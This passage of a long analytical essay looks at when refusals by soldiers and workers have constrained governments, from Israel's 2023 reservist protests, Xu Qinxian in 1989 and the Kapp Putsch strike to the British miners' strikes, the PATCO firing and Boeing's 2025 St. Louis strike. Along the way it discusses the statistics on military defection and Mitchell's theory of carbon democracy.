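On 27 March the Histadrut, Israel's main trade union federation, called a general strike. Flights stopped leaving the main airport, the ports stopped work, and hospitals cut back to emergency treatment. Many employers supported the strike, so banks and shopping chains closed too, and employers were unlikely to hire replacements. That evening Netanyahu suspended the bill on judicial appointments. The Histadrut ended its strike, and Gallant kept his post.

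Nobody can say how much the reservists contributed to this. Their threats had failed to stop the bill for weeks, while the general strike got a result within a day. But the strike followed Gallant's dismissal, and he had spoken out largely because of the refusals, so the reservists probably had most of their influence through him. The concession only delayed the changes, since the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a revised law on appointing judges in March 2025.

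### July 2023: more signatures and no general strike

In July the coalition returned with a narrower bill that would stop courts from overturning decisions by the government or its ministers for being extremely unreasonable. On 21 July, 1,142 air force reservists, including 235 fighter pilots and 173 drone operators, signed a letter saying they would suspend their voluntary duty if the bill passed. The protest group Brothers and Sisters in Arms said about 10,000 reservists from other branches would stop volunteering too.

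The Knesset passed the law on 24 July by 64 votes to none, after the opposition walked out. The Histadrut's leader had tried to negotiate a compromise but did not call a general strike. About 150 large companies closed for the day, a much smaller stoppage than in March.

The contrast suggests that the general strike mattered more than the refusals. But this is only one comparison, and other things had also changed. The July bill did less than the one on judges, the coalition could not easily back down twice, and Gallant voted with the government this time. The threat was also weaker than one might expect from the number of people refusing, because it would have taken effect only months later, when the pilots' training lapsed, and the coalition needed only a few days to pass the law.

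Some reservists did stop reporting for duty, and the army admitted limited damage to its readiness. Brothers and Sisters in Arms suspended its protests on 7 October, the day Hamas attacked Israel, and reservists who had refused to train returned to duty in large numbers.

On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the July law by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges held that, in extreme cases, the court could overrule even a Basic Law, which has constitutional status in Israel. The protesters therefore got what they had wanted through petitions to the court, at a time when the reservists were flying again.

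In April 2025 close to a thousand current and former air force reservists published another letter, calling on the government to bring home the hostages Hamas still held, even if this meant ending the war. They argued that the fighting now served mainly political and personal interests. Although they did not threaten to refuse duty, the air force decided, with the support of the army's chief of staff, to dismiss the signatories who were still serving. Most signatories had already retired, so the air force lost far fewer pilots by dismissing the rest than it would have by punishing everyone who signed in 2023.

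### Beijing, 1989: the general who was replaced

Many German sailors refused together, but General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's elite 38th Group Army, refused his orders almost alone. On 18 May 1989, while students were occupying Tiananmen Square, his superiors ordered him to bring 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing.

The most detailed account of Xu's reply is Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English transcript of his court martial in 1990. Xu told the court that he had called the protests a political movement that needed a political solution. He had thought the police would be enough, and that if the leaders insisted on field troops, the troops should wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said the lines were clear in a battle, but in Beijing soldiers and civilians, good people and bad, would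 be mixed together. He had warned that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history".

Prosecutors also accused him of saying that the state, rather than the Communist Party, should issue such an order. Xu denied this but admitted suggesting that the legislature could discuss the matter, along with the leading bodies of the party and the government. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, thinks Xu's denial was probably true, because an officer of his rank would hardly have disputed the party's command of the army.

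Xu did telephone the order to his army. He said in court that he thought the unit should carry it out, but that he was unwilling to take part himself. According to Torigian, his fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead them after all, and he began giving instructions. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him.

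The 38th Group Army set out for the centre of Beijing on 20 May without the general who had refused to lead it. Crowds of residents blocked its path and delayed it far longer than his refusal had. On the night of 3 June the army tried again under a new commander and shot its way through the west of the city. Estimates of the death toll range from just over 200 to about 2,600.

A general outranks a stoker, but his superiors can replace him overnight because an army trains deputies to take over if its commander falls ill or dies. China's leadership also brought in troops from at least 13 armies across the country, far more than it needed, so it could have done without one reluctant unit. Seven retired generals signed a letter against using force, but they no longer commanded any soldiers they could withhold. Xu said as part of his defence that the soldiers would have enforced martial law whether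 he commanded them or not.

Xu's refusal worried his superiors. News of it quickly reached the students, and leaflets in the square called him a hero of democracy. Torigian argues that Yang made an example of him so that nobody would waver at a more critical moment. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

### How often regimes fall when soldiers defect

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure such effects across many countries. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or break away from a state. It counts a campaign as a success if the campaign reached its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

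For each campaign they recorded, yes or no, whether the security forces defected. A yes required "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders", so desertion by individuals was not enough. The revolt at Kiel would meet this test, but Xu's refusal alone would not, because his army carried out its orders. The data would not include a campaign against a single law, like the Israeli protests.

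Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. The figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of successes for every failure. Multiplying the probability itself by 46 would take any campaign that already had a fair chance above 100 per cent. Suppose that campaigns without defections succeed once for every two failures, a one-in-three chance if partial successes are left out. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, or a 96 per cent chance, so the probability roughly triples.

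This estimate is less certain than it sounds, because it comes from 94 campaigns and a model with nine variables, and the published table gives no margin of error. For violent campaigns the ratio was only about two and was not statistically significant. Nonviolent campaigns could also succeed without defections, which occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful ones. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, regimes fell without such defections from their armies.

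Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), gives a more modest figure, which a review of the same title in E-International Relations quotes as a 60 per cent increase in the probability of success. An erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables were added to the book's web page in April 2026, so the older figures need to be checked against them.

The corrections came as other researchers were challenging the book's main claim, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. One problem is that some campaigns are missing from the data. If a government arrests a few dozen organisers in the first week, their campaign may leave no trace in the histories from which researchers collect cases. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent,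 and only three of those had succeeded.

Dworschak then added invented but realistic failures to one of the book's main models, which covered 134 campaigns. Adding just one nonviolent failure usually made the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, arguing that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its thesis. Neither Dworschak nor Crabtree and Holbein claim that nonviolence makes failure more likely.

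Missing cases may have made the figure for defections too high or too low. If the forgotten campaigns failed because soldiers loyally broke them up, adding them would make defection look even more important. Adding forgotten mutinies that governments suppressed would make it look less important. Such mutinies can easily escape notice. Few people would remember the German naval protests of 1917 if the fleet had not mutinied again a year later.

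A more serious objection is that soldiers may defect because they can see that the regime is finished. In an invented example, 40 of 100 regimes facing protests will fall whatever their soldiers do. Soldiers are good at spotting these and seldom defect from the others, so defection would be associated with a regime's fall even if it did not cause it.

| | Regime falls | Regime survives |
|---|---|---|
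| Soldiers defect | 30 | 3 |
| Soldiers stay loyal | 10 | 57 |

The odds of success are 30 to 3 with defections and 10 to 57 without them, so the odds are 57 times as high when soldiers defect. This ratio is larger than the published one, even though defections have no effect in the example.

The real data cannot rule this out. Stephan and Chenoweth coded each campaign once, for its peak year, and acknowledge that they cannot establish causes without the order of events. Both explanations apply to Germany. The sailors refused after their generals had given up on victory, so the regime's weakness helped cause the mutiny. But the soldiers in Berlin might have obeyed on 9 November if they had not heard that councils already controlled half the country's large cities.

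It is also unclear how protesters can bring about defections. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, still describe the evidence as limited and mixed, partly because researchers have lumped together different kinds of disloyalty, such as a pilot skipping training and a regiment joining the rebels. The same researchers and a co-author have since published a dataset, *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (2026).

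### The democratic objection

Many Israelis who disliked the judicial overhaul were still uneasy about the reservists' threats. In a democracy, voters choose the government and the armed forces serve it. A fighter pilot has one vote, like everybody else, but also has years of state-provided training, and the state cannot quickly train a replacement. A pilot who uses that leverage to block a law gains a say over legislation that voters never granted.

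Any faction can use the same method. In March 1914 dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than march against the Ulster opponents of Home Rule, which the elected government was about to pass into law. Ministers gave the officers written assurances that they then had to disown. In 2005 some Israeli rabbis urged soldiers to refuse to remove Jewish settlers from Gaza. Anyone who defends the pilots of 2023 for following their consciences has to explain why those soldiers could not do the same.

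The reservists' defenders reply that stopping voluntary work is quite different from a coup. Officers who stage a coup use force to impose their own policy, while a reservist who goes home deprives the government of a pilot but none of its legal powers. This is a fair answer to the charge of mutiny, but it is less convincing on the question of pressure. The threat worked, if it worked at all, by making the country harder to defend, which would also have endangered Israelis who had voted for the coalition.

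Many reservists also replied that they had volunteered to defend a democracy with independent courts, and that the government was changing the terms. They had a personal interest in those courts too. The International Criminal Court is supposed to step in only when a country does not genuinely investigate its own soldiers, so a weaker Israeli judiciary could expose pilots to prosecution abroad. Their argument depends on how much damage the legislation would have done, which Israelis disagreed about. It is stronger for the March bill, which would have changed who chose the judges, than for the July law, which removed one ground for overruling ministers.

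The objection hardly applies to the German sailors, because the admirals had acted without the government's knowledge. By refusing to sail, the crews protected the chancellor's negotiations from his own navy. It does not apply to Xu either, since no voters had chosen the leaders who sent the army into Beijing.

It also has less force against soldiers who refuse a particular act than against those who refuse to serve a particular government. In 2003, 27 Israeli pilots said they would not carry out air strikes on Palestinian towns, which they considered illegal and immoral. Their refusal left the cabinet free to pass any law it liked. Israeli courts have held since the 1950s that a soldier must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. The pilots of 2003 could at least argue that this rule covered them, but nobody thought it was unlawful to attend a training flight in July 2023.

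## General stoppages, and how governments learned to outlast them

In March 1920 a refusal to fire nearly ended German democracy. Gustav Noske, who had calmed the sailors at Kiel and was now defence minister, had ordered two Freikorps brigades to disband. The Freikorps were volunteer units that the republic had used against left-wing risings. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, rejected the order and, on the night of 12 March, sent one of the brigades, 5,000 to 6,000 men under Hermann Ehrhardt, to occupy the capital. Noske asked his senior commanders to defend the government buildings, and all but two refused to have their soldiers shoot at other soldiers.

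The cabinet fled early on Saturday 13 March, and Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian civil servant, declared himself chancellor. President Friedrich Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers had no troops they could rely on, so they called a general strike to stay in office. By his own account, Ebert had joined the strike committee of January 1918 only to end that strike.

### Four days in Berlin

Most unions joined the call the same day. The strike began in Berlin on Sunday and had spread across Germany by Monday. Gas, water and electricity failed in the capital, the newspapers stopped, and army units in the city could reach each other only by courier. The usual estimate is up to 12 million strikers, which would have been more than a third of the German labour force, though nobody could have counted them accurately without newspapers or trains.

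Officials also refused to cooperate. German History in Documents and Images reports that the Berlin ministries stayed loyal to the legitimate government and that the Reichsbank, the central bank, would not pay the putschists. Kapp had plenty of soldiers but few people who could run a power station or a ministry. Some writers expect AI systems to do that work for future plotters. Kapp promised elections and threatened strikers with death, but they did not return to work. He resigned on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to hold on as a military dictator, but his commanders deserted him, and he resigned the next day.

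*Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider 2021) credits the unions with saving democracy. Officials deserve some of the credit too, since many of them refused to cooperate with Kapp before the strike started. But the administration in the eastern provinces accepted him, and many senior officials elsewhere sympathised with him and waited to see who would win. The strike gave them good reason to keep waiting, because Kapp could not keep the water running and looked unlikely to last.

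The coup was also badly prepared. Lüttwitz brought Kapp's group into the plot only two days before the march, and they agreed to his timetable partly because they had heard the police were about to arrest them. Well-known conservatives turned down posts in the new government, and most regional army commanders avoided taking sides. Historians generally agree that the plotters had too little support and too many different aims to succeed. Even so, a weak regime can last for months if it has money, electricity and obedient clerks, and the strike is the best explanation for why this one lasted only four days.

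The stoppage worked quickly because nobody can store electricity or telephone calls in useful amounts, so the strikers did not have to wait for a stock to run down. A long wait would also have hurt their own families, who had no water or gas either.

When Chancellor Franz von Papen removed Prussia's Social Democratic government by emergency decree in July 1932, union leaders decided against another general strike. More than five million Germans were then registered as unemployed, so employers could have replaced many strikers within days.

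The restored government then used troops against some of the workers who had defended the republic in 1920. In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, workers had armed themselves against Kapp's supporters, and some on the far left went on to attempt a revolution. Their "Red Army" had at least 50,000 members. The government sent in the regular army and the Freikorps, including the Loewenfeld brigade, which Noske had ordered to disband a month earlier. Commanders who had refused to fire on mutinous soldiers in Berlin were willing to fire on workers. The troops killed more than 1,000 of the rebels, many of whom they shot after capture.

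Most of the putschists went free under an amnesty. The unions forced Noske out of office, but they could not make the new cabinet carry out the reforms it had promised them. The governing coalition lost its majority in the June election.

### Why the miners won in 1972 and 1974

British coal miners were in a weaker position than the Berlin power workers in one respect, because coal can be stockpiled. When they struck over pay on 9 January 1972, the power stations held roughly two months' supply, and many commentators expected the miners to lose.

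The government declared a state of emergency on 9 February, only a month into the strike, and power cuts followed. The miners had sent pickets to the power stations as well as the pits. Railway workers and many lorry drivers refused to cross the picket lines, so coal could not be moved from stations with plenty to those running out. The pickets also held up other essential supplies, including the oil that coal-fired stations need to light their boilers.

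The emergency came after 31 days, so the government could in effect use only about half of its two months' stock of coal. A government planning for a strike has to consider where its coal is and who will move it, as well as how much it has.

The most famous picket was at Saltley in Birmingham, where lorries were collecting coke from a large depot. On 10 February thousands of engineering workers from the city's factories marched there to join the miners, and the police closed the gates. Closing the depot affected the electricity supply less than the pickets at the power stations did, but ministers saw that other workers would strike for the miners and that the police could not always keep a gate open. A court of inquiry soon recommended a large pay rise, and the miners went back to work at the end of February after winning that and a little more.

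The next dispute started in November 1973, when the miners banned overtime. They had good timing, because Arab oil producers had just cut their exports and the price of oil was rising steeply. The Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, put most of industry on a three-day week from 1 January 1974. Firms could use electricity on only three specified days a week, though hospitals, supermarkets and newspaper printers were exempt.

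With this rationing, coal stocks held up better than ministers had feared. But the three-day week was expensive, and it reminded the country every day that the government was losing control.

The miners voted for a full strike, which began on 10 February, and Heath called an election for the end of the month on the question of who governed Britain. He narrowly lost office, and the new Labour government settled the strike on terms close to what the miners wanted. The miners won before the coal stocks ran out because Heath lost the support of voters first.

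### The Ulster strike of May 1974

The new prime minister, Harold Wilson, lost a fight over electricity within three months of taking office. Since January, Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists had shared power in a Northern Ireland executive led by the unionist Brian Faulkner. Many unionists hated the executive, and they hated the plan for a Council of Ireland linking the region with Dublin even more. The Ulster Workers' Council, a loyalist group formed by the shipyard union leader Harry Murray, called a general strike from 15 May.

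Most people went to work on the first morning. The Ulster Defence Association, a large Protestant paramilitary organisation, backed the council. Its men put up roadblocks, visited factories and told workers to go home. By the afternoon much of Belfast had shut. When Len Murray, the head of Britain's Trades Union Congress, led a march back to the shipyard on 21 May, only about 200 people joined him.

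The roadblocks could keep workers out of a factory, but a determined army could have cleared them. The power stations were harder to deal with. Their workforce was largely Protestant, above all at Ballylumford, the biggest station. The strikers reduced output in stages, which let them decide how much of the region had light and heat each day. They also issued passes to essential workers and controlled much of the petrol supply, so people began to apply to the strike committee for things they would normally have got from the state.

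The army could guard a power station but had too few engineers who knew how to run one. A large station has its own arrangement of boilers, turbines and controls, and a mistake can wreck equipment that takes months to replace. The army would have needed the supervisors to stay, but they made clear that they would not work beside troops. Commanders were also reluctant to take on the loyalists while already fighting the Irish Republican Army.

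On 27 May soldiers took over several petrol stations. In response, the strike committee threatened to withdraw its members from all essential services and leave the army to run them. Officials warned that without electricity the pumps would stop and sewage could flood low-lying parts of Belfast. Faulkner wanted the British government to negotiate with the strikers, and when it refused he resigned on 28 May. The British government soon resumed direct rule of the region.

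It is hard to know how many people supported the strike, because refusing to join it was dangerous. Loyalists killed 39 civilians in those two weeks, 33 of them with bombs in Dublin and Monaghan, across the border. They also shot dead two brothers whose pub near Ballymena had stayed open. But intimidation cannot be the only reason people took part. In the British general election that February, opponents of the power-sharing agreement had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats with about half the vote. Support for the strike also seems to have grown after Wilson accused the strikers on television of sponging on Westminster.

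The strikers could claim a mandate from the February vote, but Faulkner's executive rested on an assembly elected in 1973. Its Catholic members had entered government by constitutional means after half a century of exclusion. A few hundred power workers, with gunmen keeping others at home, brought down the executive without another vote, using the kind of strike that had saved an elected government in Berlin.

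### Replacing America's air traffic controllers

Air traffic control cannot be stockpiled either. On 3 August 1981 about 11,400 of the 17,272 American controllers walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's special investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted a $10,000 rise for everyone, a four-day, 32-hour week and earlier retirement.

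Federal law forbade government employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return and then dismissed those who had not, many of whom had thought he was bluffing. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, puts the number who lost their jobs at 11,350.

Most airline flights still operated as scheduled. Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, a news report from that August, puts the share at 65 per cent on Monday, 67 on Tuesday, 72 on Wednesday and 83 on Thursday. The safety board found that capacity over the first two months ranged from 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' pre-strike schedules.

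The government had prepared for this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had been working on a contingency plan since the late 1970s, and PATCO had prepared for a strike just as openly. Ruth Hamlin describes the plan in detail in a master's thesis. As Hamlin (1985), in *Technology as Strikebreaker*, explains, the FAA found the labour and reduced the need for it at the same time:

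- About 3,000 supervisors became full-time controllers, and more than 1,000 managers who had once been controllers had requalified in the months before the strike.
- Around 800 military controllers came in after training on the job.
- Staff worked up to 60 hours a week in August, and spent at least six hours a day directing traffic instead of about four.
- The FAA closed 70 quieter control towers and moved their staff to busier ones.
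- Most small private aircraft at first lost access to the system in which controllers keep planes apart.

A computerised system called *flow control* helped the smaller workforce handle more flights. Airlines prefer to schedule flights in the morning and evening, when most people want to travel, so before the strike the FAA needed enough controllers for those peaks, and many had less to do at other times. Flow control spread departures evenly through the day and kept planes on the ground until there was room for them. One controller could then handle an area that two or more had shared.

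With no stock, the formula for days until shortage gives zero whenever *r* is below 1, and flights were indeed short on the first day. PATCO wrongly assumed that any serious shortage would force the government to settle. About four fifths of airline flights were running, and although passengers grumbled, most of them supported Reagan. The controllers would have done better with allies. Magnuson points out that the machinists who serviced the jets could have grounded most of them quickly, but the machinists and pilots reported for work.

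The FAA was able to keep planes flying without the strikers long before it could permanently replace them. A trainee normally took four to five years to qualify fully. After the strike, the FAA halved that time, and more than 45,000 people applied for training within four weeks, but about half of those it hired failed or dropped out. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked the numbers in GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

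| Date | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|
| July 1981, before the strike | 13,200 |
| After the dismissals | about 3,400 |
| September 1985 | about 9,300 |
| September 1990 | 10,800 |

Nine years after the strike, the FAA was still about 2,400 short of the old figure, but it had planned to manage with fewer controllers anyway. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the total workforce only 4 per cent below the agency's own goal, although some of the busiest centres had much larger shortages. Traffic recovered sooner. Hamlin estimates the system returned to full capacity within two to two and a half years, and GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) found fewer controllers handling considerably more traffic than before the strike.

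Flying may have become less safe as a result. In 1981 the safety board thought the system could operate safely, partly because it was handling fewer planes. By 1986 traffic had reached record levels, and the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that had also assessed the system just after the strike, concluded that it was less safe than before the walkout. But most controllers and managers in the auditors' survey rated the system adequate or better. Hamlin argues that the FAA's records of near misses were too poor to settle the question.

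She also rejects the government's claim that technology had replaced the strikers. The FAA gave controllers no new equipment in the first three years, and people still had to keep the planes apart. The computers broke the strike by helping a small workforce cope until the FAA could train a new one. An employer can therefore defeat strikers without automating their jobs if it has software that lets a small staff handle more work.

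In December 2010, a dispute with air traffic controllers closed most of Spain's airspace. The government declared a state of alert, put the controllers under military law and ordered them back to work. This was quicker than Reagan's use of soldiers to replace strikers and avoided years of retraining, but it depended on the controllers obeying.

### Ridley's advice and the strike of 1984–85

British Conservatives had drawn their own lessons from Heath's defeats. In 1977 Nicholas Ridley, a free-market MP, wrote a report for his party on the nationalised industries, with an annex on how a future government could beat a major strike. It expected the most likely challenge to come from the coal miners. Ridley advised the government to:

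- build up as much coal as possible, particularly at the power stations;
- plan for coal imports;
- encourage haulage firms to recruit non-union drivers;
- fit power stations to burn oil as well as coal;
- cut the money available to strikers, so that the union would have to support them;
- train a large mobile force of police to deal with pickets.

Almost every item was meant to fix something that had gone wrong in 1972. For instance, railwaymen do not have to move coal past a picket if it is already at the power station.

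In February 1981, miners began walking out over planned pit closures. Ministers in Margaret Thatcher's government, in office since 1979, judged their coal stocks too small to withstand a strike and gave way. Over the next three years the electricity industry moved large amounts of coal from the pits to the power stations. Parliament had also cut welfare payments to strikers' families, on the assumption that they were getting strike pay from the union, whether or not they were.

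The strike began in March 1984, after the National Coal Board announced more closures. About 142,000 miners took part, and many stayed out for almost a year. They struck at a bad time, because demand for electricity falls in spring and a government with full depots could hope to last until autumn without much trouble.

The power stations held roughly 25 million tonnes of coal at the start of the strike and normally burned about 80 million a year, so their stock could last about 114 days. The strike went on for 362 days. By the earlier formula, the government needed substitutes for 1 − 114/362, or a little over two thirds, of the coal the stations normally burned.

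Oil supplied much of this. Britain had oil-fired power stations that had stood largely idle since oil became expensive, and the electricity board now ran them hard. Power stations burned about a third less coal in 1984 than in 1983. Since the strike affected only ten months of 1984, oil and other fuels must have replaced around 40 per cent of normal coal use during those months. The rest came from coal that the strikers had not stopped, including output from open-cast mines and the pits still working, and imports through small ports. The table adds these sources one at a time. The shares for coal are rough estimates, and the calculation ignores the difference between summer and winter.

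| Substitutes available | *r* | Days until shortage | Coal runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 114 | June 1984 |
| Oil | 0.4 | 190 | September 1984 |
| Oil, open-cast coal and imports | 0.6 | 285 | December 1984 |
| All these and the working pits | 0.85 | 760 | spring 1986 |

On these figures, the government needed the pits that kept working, most of them in Nottinghamshire, as well as a large coal stock and a lot of oil. Without those pits, power cuts would probably have started around Christmas, and the pickets who spent the summer outside Nottinghamshire collieries could have gone to the ports instead.

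Only about 2,000 of the county's 32,000 miners joined the strike. Many objected that the National Union of Mineworkers had not held a national ballot, as it had before the strikes of 1972 and 1974. In the area's own ballot in March, about three quarters voted against striking. The miners also had less reason to fear closure, since many of their pits were modern and profitable. Miners at Bevercotes, which had opened in 1965 as the first fully automated mine and would close in 1993, voted about two to one against striking.

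The police kept the Nottinghamshire pits open. Forces across the country sent officers under central coordination, and these officers turned back cars full of miners on the roads into the county. On 18 June about 5,000 pickets tried to stop lorries from collecting coke at Orgreave, near Rotherham, much as pickets had done at Saltley. This time thousands of police with horses and riot shields were waiting, and the lorries got through. Police arrested more than 11,000 people during the strike and charged over 8,000, though the trials of pickets from Orgreave collapsed.

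A much smaller union almost undid all these preparations. By law a mine could not operate without deputies, the officials responsible for safety underground, and in the autumn their union voted by a large majority to strike. A walkout would have closed the Nottinghamshire pits no matter how many miners wanted to work, so the deputies briefly had more power over the electricity supply than the 142,000 strikers. They called off the strike in late October after the coal board made a modest offer, a new review procedure for threatened pits. The procedure saved very few pits.

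The government never used soldiers, though cabinet papers released in 2014 show that ministers considered having troops move coal by lorry in July 1984, when a dock strike threatened imports. Driving lorries, unlike running the control room at Ballylumford, was work soldiers could do, but their arrival might well have brought more railway workers and dockers into the dispute. Non-union hauliers moved the coal instead, with less risk.

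On 3 March 1985 the miners voted to return to work without an agreement. The extra oil alone had cost more than £2 billion, far more than keeping the threatened pits open for another year or two would have. Ministers thought this worth paying to defeat a union that had helped bring down Heath.

### Did coal make workers powerful?

The historian Timothy Mitchell built a theory of democracy on strikes of this kind. His article *Carbon democracy*, which he later expanded into a book, traces how people produced, moved and used coal and oil, and how this affected politics. The Progressive Economics Forum's *Technology and Democracy* (2019) stresses that he wanted to study oil itself, whereas most scholars had looked only at the money it earns.

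His argument begins with the physical properties of coal. Industrial countries came to depend on huge quantities of it from the nineteenth century, and because it is heavy and bulky, it travelled from a few mining districts along a few railway lines and canals. Large numbers of people had to dig, load and carry it. Miners worked in small groups underground, where managers could rarely watch them, and this helped them organise. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off the fuel for factories, homes and transport throughout a country.

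Workers had long wanted better lives but had lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen to those demands", as Mitchell writes in a passage of his book that *Democracy and fossil fuels* reproduces. He argues that coal strikes and the threat of them helped to win legal unions, social insurance and the vote for working men in western Europe and North America.

Oil is a liquid, so it takes fewer people to extract and move than coal. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that miners and railwaymen did, and the workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. A tanker can change its destination at sea if a port closes. Mitchell compares the oil network to an electricity grid, in which current can flow around a break. He argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions. Energy Humanities'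 *Carbon Democracy* summarises the result as a shift away from a system that needed the cooperation of millions of western workers.

The British strikes fit Mitchell's account well. Oil was scarce in the winter of 1973–74, and the miners won. In 1984, previously idle oil-fired power stations did more than any other substitute for coal to defeat them. The account also explains why the government was willing to pay so much for oil, since its supply didn't depend on the miners.

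But coal gave workers this power only under certain conditions. The historian Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2021) describes a counterexample, the Fushun colliery in north-east China, once the largest coal-mining operation in East Asia. Its Japanese managers dug an enormous open pit, brought in heavy machinery and fingerprinted their Chinese workers to keep track of them. Coal from Fushun fuelled the Japanese empire and later the Communist state, and neither became a democracy. An open pit lets managers supervise miners much as the oil companies Mitchell describes supervised their crews, so the method of mining may affect workers' power as much as the fuel does.

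Oil supply also has more bottlenecks than the theory implies. Iranian oil workers went on strike in autumn 1978 and cut output from around six million barrels a day to a fraction of that, which deprived the Shah of money and fuel in the months before he fled. In September 2000 a few thousand British hauliers and farmers protested over fuel prices outside refineries and depots, and most of the country's filling stations ran dry within about a week. A tanker can go elsewhere, as Mitchell says, but petrol still has to pass through a refinery and a depot, and a filling station holds only a few days' supply.

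Northern Ireland's power stations burned mostly oil in 1974, but this did not help Faulkner. The army could not replace the people who worked in those stations, though there were fewer of them than workers in a large coalfield town. Switching to oil made governments less dependent on miners, but it left them just as dependent on the people who turned fuel into electricity.

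## Strikes in weapons factories as production is automated

On 4 August 2025, about 3,200 machinists went on strike over pay at Boeing's military factories in and around St. Louis, Missouri. They built F-15 and F/A-18 fighters, training jets, and kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. They had just turned down a four-year contract with a 20 per cent general wage rise and a $5,000 bonus for approving it, according to TRT World's *Over 3,000 Boeing fighter jet workers strike after rejecting contract*.

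The St. Louis strikers' union, the International Association of Machinists (IAM), wanted a $10,000 bonus, larger company payments into retirement accounts and more money for long-serving members. Boeing's machinists around Seattle, who build airliners, had won a 38 per cent pay rise after a 53-day strike the year before. But there were ten times as many of them as in St. Louis, and their strike cost Boeing, its suppliers and its customers about $9.6 billion. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told analysts that he "wouldn't worry too much" about St. Louis.

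### What Boeing could build without its machinists

Boeing qualified some of its managers to work on the production line and brought in temporary workers. After seven weeks it also started to recruit permanent replacements, as Breaking Defense's *Amid strike, Boeing taking rare step of hiring permanent replacements* (2025) reported. American employers may do this in a strike over pay, and strikers who have been replaced then have to wait for a vacancy. Boeing told employees on its strike web page, *Revised Strike Settlement Offer*, that they could avoid this by crossing the picket line before it filled their jobs, which gave each striker a reason to go back before the others did.

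The substitutes kept up production of bomb guidance kits much better than production of aircraft. In late September Boeing was delivering the kits, called Joint Direct Attack Munitions, at roughly the same pace as before the strike. But the strike halted the production line for the F-15EX, the newest version of the fighter, until 17 November, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *F-15EX Production Rebounds, Deliveries Continue*. Boeing could still finish jets that had been almost complete in August, and the Air Force received one on 19 August and the next on 16 November. Boeing had been building about one a month, so deliveries fell roughly two aircraft behind.

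In the formula for days until shortage, *r* stayed near 1 for bomb kits and fell close to zero for new fighters. The claim about the kits comes from Boeing, but it is plausible because kits are far simpler than aircraft and newcomers can learn to assemble them sooner.

The delay had some military effect. By May 2026 the Air Force had temporarily sent F-22 fighters to Kadena Air Base in Japan, which was still waiting for its F-15EXs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Delays Drove Boost to Air Force's F-15EX Buy*. But the Air Force remained a Boeing customer after the strike. Its budget proposal that spring more than doubled the number of F-15EXs it planned to buy, from 129 to 267.

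In late October the strikers rejected another offer by 51 per cent to 49. On 13 November, the 101st day of the strike, 68 per cent voted to accept one. The contract gave them a 24 per cent rise over five years and a $6,000 bonus (Rivas, 2025, *Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract*). The August offer had been 20 per cent over four years, so the extra 4 per cent came entirely from the extra year. The union did not get the $10,000 bonus or the better retirement payments.

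Boeing calculated that each striker had lost about $22,000 in wages and $4,400 in benefits by day 92. The company had an interest in making the loss look large, and it used the higher wage from its own offer, though it left out overtime. Even half that loss would be far more than the $1,000 added to the bonus.

One striker, Brandon Thiel, told Reuters that Boeing had outlasted its workers, and that many were tired and worried about the coming holidays (Catchpole and Tiwary, *Striking Boeing workers approve labor deal, ending over three-month walkout*). The replacement workers added to the pressure. Boeing promised to take every striker back if they approved the offer, but warned that it could not guarantee this later. Senators from both parties had urged the company to negotiate, and five Democrats wrote that hastily recruited workers would endanger the people who flew the jets. Boeing still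 refused to raise the overall value of its offer.

### Bullets, destroyers and helicopter engines

American weapons workers struck several more times in 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran and the Pentagon wanted more of almost every weapon. In March, 627 designers, technicians and clerks walked out at Bath Iron Works in Maine, which builds destroyers. They made up less than a tenth of the workforce, and the shipyard planned to keep working with salaried staff and subcontractors, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds go on strike at major Navy shipbuilder in Maine over wages* (2026). The strikers approved a new contract within a week. A week without designers may not delay a destroyer, since shipbuilders can work for some time from existing drawings.

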